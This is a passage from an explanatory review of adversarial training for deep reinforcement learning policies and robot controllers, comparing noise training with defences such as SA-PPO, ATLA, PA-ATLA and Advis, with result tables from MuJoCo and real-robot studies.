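| Smallest l2 norm | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.45σ | 4.2ε |
| Smallest l1 norm | 1 | 0 | σ | ε |

Training with a little noise gives weights close to those in the first row, and training against a weak adversary gives weights close to those in the second. The noise-trained model is less than half as sensitive to noise as the adversarially trained one, but more than four times as sensitive to the adversary. Ordinary gradient descent from zero weights also reaches the weights in the first row, so noise training does not reduce the worst case here.

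Whether training with random noise conflicts with training against an adversary depends on how the adversary's perturbation is limited. If its l2 norm can be at most ρ, the worst squared error is (|e| + ρ‖w‖₂)², and both kinds of training favour weights w with a small l2 norm.

These formulas are only approximate for deep policies. For small noise, the gradient at each training observation replaces w, and the network's curvature adds another term of the same order. Noise training therefore flattens the policy mainly near the training observations. The formulas also assume a fixed target for each input, but in reinforcement learning a perturbed action changes which states come next. A gradient search may miss the worst perturbation of a deep network, so training can make the policy robust to the harmful perturbations the search finds but leave it vulnerable to others.

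### Noise in the network's parameters

Training can add noise to the weights instead of the input. In the linear model, this adds σ²‖x‖₂² to the expected squared error, which does not depend on w and so favours no particular weights. In a network with several layers, noise in one layer passes through the weights of the next, and training can change those weights in response.

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) tested whether NoisyNets, which add random noise to the weights of their later layers, resist adversarial attacks. Training adjusts the size of the noise along with the weights. They trained two ordinary DQNs and two NoisyNets on each of three Atari games, then attacked them using the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The attacks did less damage to the NoisyNets in all three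 games, whether or not the adversary had access to the network.

The weight noise may not explain all of the difference between the two types of network. It also replaced the random actions that a DQN normally takes to explore the game, so the two types learned from different experience. The experiment also used only two networks of each type per game, and its attack was weak because it took a single gradient step.

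### Three forms of adversarial training

The simplest form of adversarial training attacks some of the observations while the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 by attacking half of the frames during DQN training, and found it mostly ineffective against strong attacks. They proposed adding a penalty on changes in the policy's output instead. The version for PPO, called SA-PPO, repeats these steps:

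1. The policy collects episodes with clean observations.
2. For each observation, a search looks for the perturbation within the budget that changes the action distribution the most.
3. The update minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus κ times the size of that change, where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a linear policy whose action is a single number with standard deviation s, the penalty is κε²‖w‖₁²/(2s²), so it penalises the l1 norm, as in regression. If the search in the second step uses provable bounds on the network's output, the resulting policy's robustness can also be guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues certified that no perturbation within the budget would change any action during the Pong games they ran.

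The penalty treats every change of action alike, whether or not it lowers the reward, and it applies to each step separately. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for the whole episode. It alternates between training an SA-RL attacker to lower a fixed policy's reward and training the policy on episodes in which the fixed attacker perturbs its observations. The policy may change its actions under attack as long as it still earns reward. Zhang and colleagues also found that policies with memory can be more robust, since past observations help to reveal the true state.

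Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. It needs fewer training steps than ATLA.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a policy against an adversary that applies disturbance forces to the robot. The policy and the adversary have opposite rewards and take turns learning. Because the disturbances are physical, RARL prepares a policy more for pushes than for false sensor readings. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) warns that an unconstrained adversary can destabilise training by repeatedly driving the robot into states from which it cannot recover. Its method adjusts the strength of the disturbance according to how risky the current state is.

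The size of the training perturbations matters for observation attacks too. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, weak perturbations teach the policy little, while overly strong ones can make the task unsolvable. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that training at one fixed size protects a policy mainly against attacks of that size, and much less against considerably smaller or larger ones. Drawing a new size at random each time protected policies against a wider range of sizes.

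### Comparisons between the two kinds of training

A fair test would train one policy on random observation perturbations and another on adversarial ones of equal length, then attack both with the same strong adversary. The published comparisons each differ from this in some way. Kos and Song retrained a Pong policy on each kind of perturbation and found that training on adversarial ones was somewhat more effective, but their random perturbations were much larger than their adversarial ones.

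*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the two at more similar strength, but with disturbances to actions rather than observations. In its tests, one action was either random or chosen by a trained adversary for every ten that the policy chose. Both kinds of training made a DQN more robust, but training against an adversary helped more. The paper's explanation is that random disturbances are weaker, which fits the small noise penalty in the linear model. An action has far fewer dimensions than an image, so the gap could be larger for observations.

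Another approach is to test whether a directed search still finds failures in policies trained with noise. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, using 15 policies trained with simulated sensor noise to control simulated robots. They shifted the robot's true state slightly, either at random or with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next one, and counted how often the robot then became unsafe.

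The search found a higher failure rate than random shifts did for all 15 policies. For one HalfCheetah policy, the search's rate was 9.43 per cent, 26 times the 0.36 per cent under random shifts, while for one Hopper policy the rates were 1.97 and 1.71 per cent. Training with noise had not removed the difference between random and directed disturbances, but it is unclear whether it had reduced it, because there were no matching policies trained on clean observations.

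### How a stronger attack changes the result

Sun and colleagues tested SA-PPO, ATLA and PA-ATLA on the four MuJoCo robots, with the same budgets as for the undefended policies. Their ATLA policies also had memory and the SA-PPO penalty. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Training | Clean | Random noise | SA-RL attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 | 856 |
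| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 3,165 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,325 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,129 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 6,215 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
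| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Noise lowered no score by more than 4 per cent, except that of SA-PPO on Hopper, whereas the stronger of the two attacks lowered every score by at least 30 per cent. The Ant results show that performance under noise is a poor guide to the worst case. Under noise, the undefended policy scored 5,261, SA-PPO 4,986 and PA-ATLA 5,496. Under the PA-AD attack, the undefended policy scored −2,580, SA-PPO −1,296 and PA-ATLA 2,986.

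Testing with a moderately strong attack can also overstate a policy's robustness. Under the SA-RL attack, ATLA and PA-ATLA protected Ant equally well, but the PA-AD attack reduced the ATLA policy's reward to almost nothing. PA-ATLA has an advantage under PA-AD because it trained against that attack. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy scored 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, so its resistance to one learned attacker did not fully extend to another.

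Later experiments with the same defences gave quite different worst-case scores. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, retrained SA-PPO 17 times with its official code and reported the median result under six attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, rewrote the defences in a new software library and tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. The next table gives the lowest score in each set of tests, with Sun and colleagues' results under 2021.

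| Robot | SA-PPO, 2021 | SA-PPO, 2025 | SA-PPO, 2026 | PA-ATLA, 2021 | PA-ATLA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1,286 | 1,129 | 1,529 | 615 |
| Walker | 1,042 | 997 | 401 | 2,248 | 1,624 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 1,443 | 3,796 | 3,840 | 1,934 |
| Ant | −1,296 | 2,355 | – | 2,986 | – |

PA-ATLA did worse in 2026 on all three robots for which there are results, and SA-PPO beat it on two of them. The larger number of attackers may explain part of the drop, but not the rise in SA-PPO's worst score on HalfCheetah, so differences in training must matter too. Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps, which may disadvantage PA-ATLA because it has to train an attacker as well as a policy.

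They also explain why so many attackers are necessary. Attacks such as PA-AD have their own training settings, such as learning rates. When Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of these settings against six defences, the strongest 5 per cent against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another. A tester who reuses the settings that defeated an older defence may therefore overestimate how robust a new one is.

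### The cost in ordinary performance

Li and colleagues measured the drawback of training against an adversary by comparing ordinary PPO with a version that maximises only the reward under the strongest attack it can find.

| Robot | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: worst | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
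| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean reward by 32 to 72 per cent. The adversarially trained Ant policy lost almost no reward under attack, but its clean reward was less than a third of the ordinary policy's.

If perturbations never make an observation look like a state with a different best action, a single policy is in theory best both with and without the adversary. Li and colleagues, who consider only such perturbations, argue that gradient-based training has trouble finding this policy. Training improves a policy in small steps, and the strongest adversary sharply lowers the measured reward of any fragile policy along the way. Training can then get stuck at a robust but poor policy because every small change looks worse. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting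 policies ended at such a point.

The proposed remedy, BAR-PPO, trains against a milder adversary that changes the action distribution as much as possible regardless of reward, and combines this with the ordinary PPO objective. Its clean rewards were 3,684 on Hopper, 4,732 on Walker, 4,837 on HalfCheetah and 5,024 on Ant, at most 7 per cent below ordinary PPO. Its worst scores, in the same order, were 1,340, 2,699, 3,181 and 2,825, all higher than those of the purely adversarial version.

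The large losses in the table therefore come from one severe form of adversarial training. In the same experiments, SA-PPO's clean reward was at most about 5 per cent below ordinary PPO's on any robot, and it was higher on Hopper and Walker. Sun and colleagues found a larger loss on HalfCheetah, where their SA-PPO policy scored 3,632 on clean observations, about half their undefended policy's score. The strength of the penalty may explain much of the difference between experiments.

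Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, uses ordinary episodes to estimate the reward under attack, so it doesn't need an attacker. It first bounds how far a perturbation within the budget could move the policy's average action. It uses these bounds to construct a pessimistic policy, which makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the bounds allow. It then weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the pessimistic policy would have been to take the same actions, a technique called importance sampling. The weighted average reward is the estimate of the reward under attack. Training raises that estimate or narrows its gap to the ordinary reward.

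Each weight is the product of one ratio per step, so the weights are unstable over long episodes. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.00003. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and increases the attack budget gradually during training.

The table gives the clean score and the lowest score under any learned attacker. RADIAL penalises an upper bound on the loss under perturbation, and WocaR trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case reward.

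| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the highest worst-case score on every robot, though its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was only 2 per cent, far less than the variation between episodes. It also had the lowest clean score on Hopper. On Walker, the order of the methods other than RADIAL by clean score is the reverse of their order by worst-case score. The table has no row for ordinary PPO, so it shows a trade-off among defences but not how much clean score each defence loses compared with no defence.

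The ranking also depends on how many attackers the average includes. On Walker, Advis did better than SA-PPO when Andam and colleagues averaged over the strongest 1 or 2 per cent of attackers, and worse when they averaged over more.

Robust training also takes more computing time. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO took 1.9 times as long as ordinary PPO and PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long, while Advis took 1.4 times as long with a similar batch size. Testing takes far more computing time than training, with about 8,300 processor-hours per robot needed to run all the learned attackers against the six methods.

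### Robot controllers that learn from examples

The strongest objections to adversarial training come from work on controllers that learn from labelled examples instead of rewards. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises the person's start and stop gestures from camera images, and another turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. They tested both networks in seven real-world scenarios.

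They trained the gesture network with the fast gradient sign method at perturbation budgets of 0, 1 and 2 grey levels out of 255. Its accuracy on clean validation images was 98.4, 92.8 and 71.9 per cent respectively, and it misclassified 2, 2 and 18 gestures across the seven real-world scenarios. A budget of 1 caused no detectable harm in the real-world tests, but a budget of 2 made the robot unreliable.

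For the laser network, Lechner and colleagues used stricter training, which guarantees that the robot never drives forward when certain readings show an obstacle within 20 centimetres. The ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, though an attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. Networks with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none. The first two failed while driving forward, in situations close to those the guarantee covers.

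Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, then asked whether larger networks and newer training methods would prevent adversarial training from reducing accuracy. They tested 456 models on three tasks, including steering a simulated car from camera images. Most ordinarily trained models completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, but none of the models trained with large attack budgets could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the car crash more often in autumn scenes, which were absent from the training data. This resembles Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained Atari policies can be more fragile when the whole image changes.

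Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. One of their own gesture models is an exception. ViT-Large, a network with 304 million weights, was trained with adversarial changes to both its images and its weights. It reached 88.9 per cent accuracy on new images and 89.7 per cent on validation images under attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 85.9 and 20.8 per cent, so the more robust version was no less accurate. The best ordinary model was much smaller and about 5 points more accurate on new images, but it had almost no resistance to attack. The tests used repeated gradient steps to attack the models, and a stronger attack might lower the 89.7 per cent.
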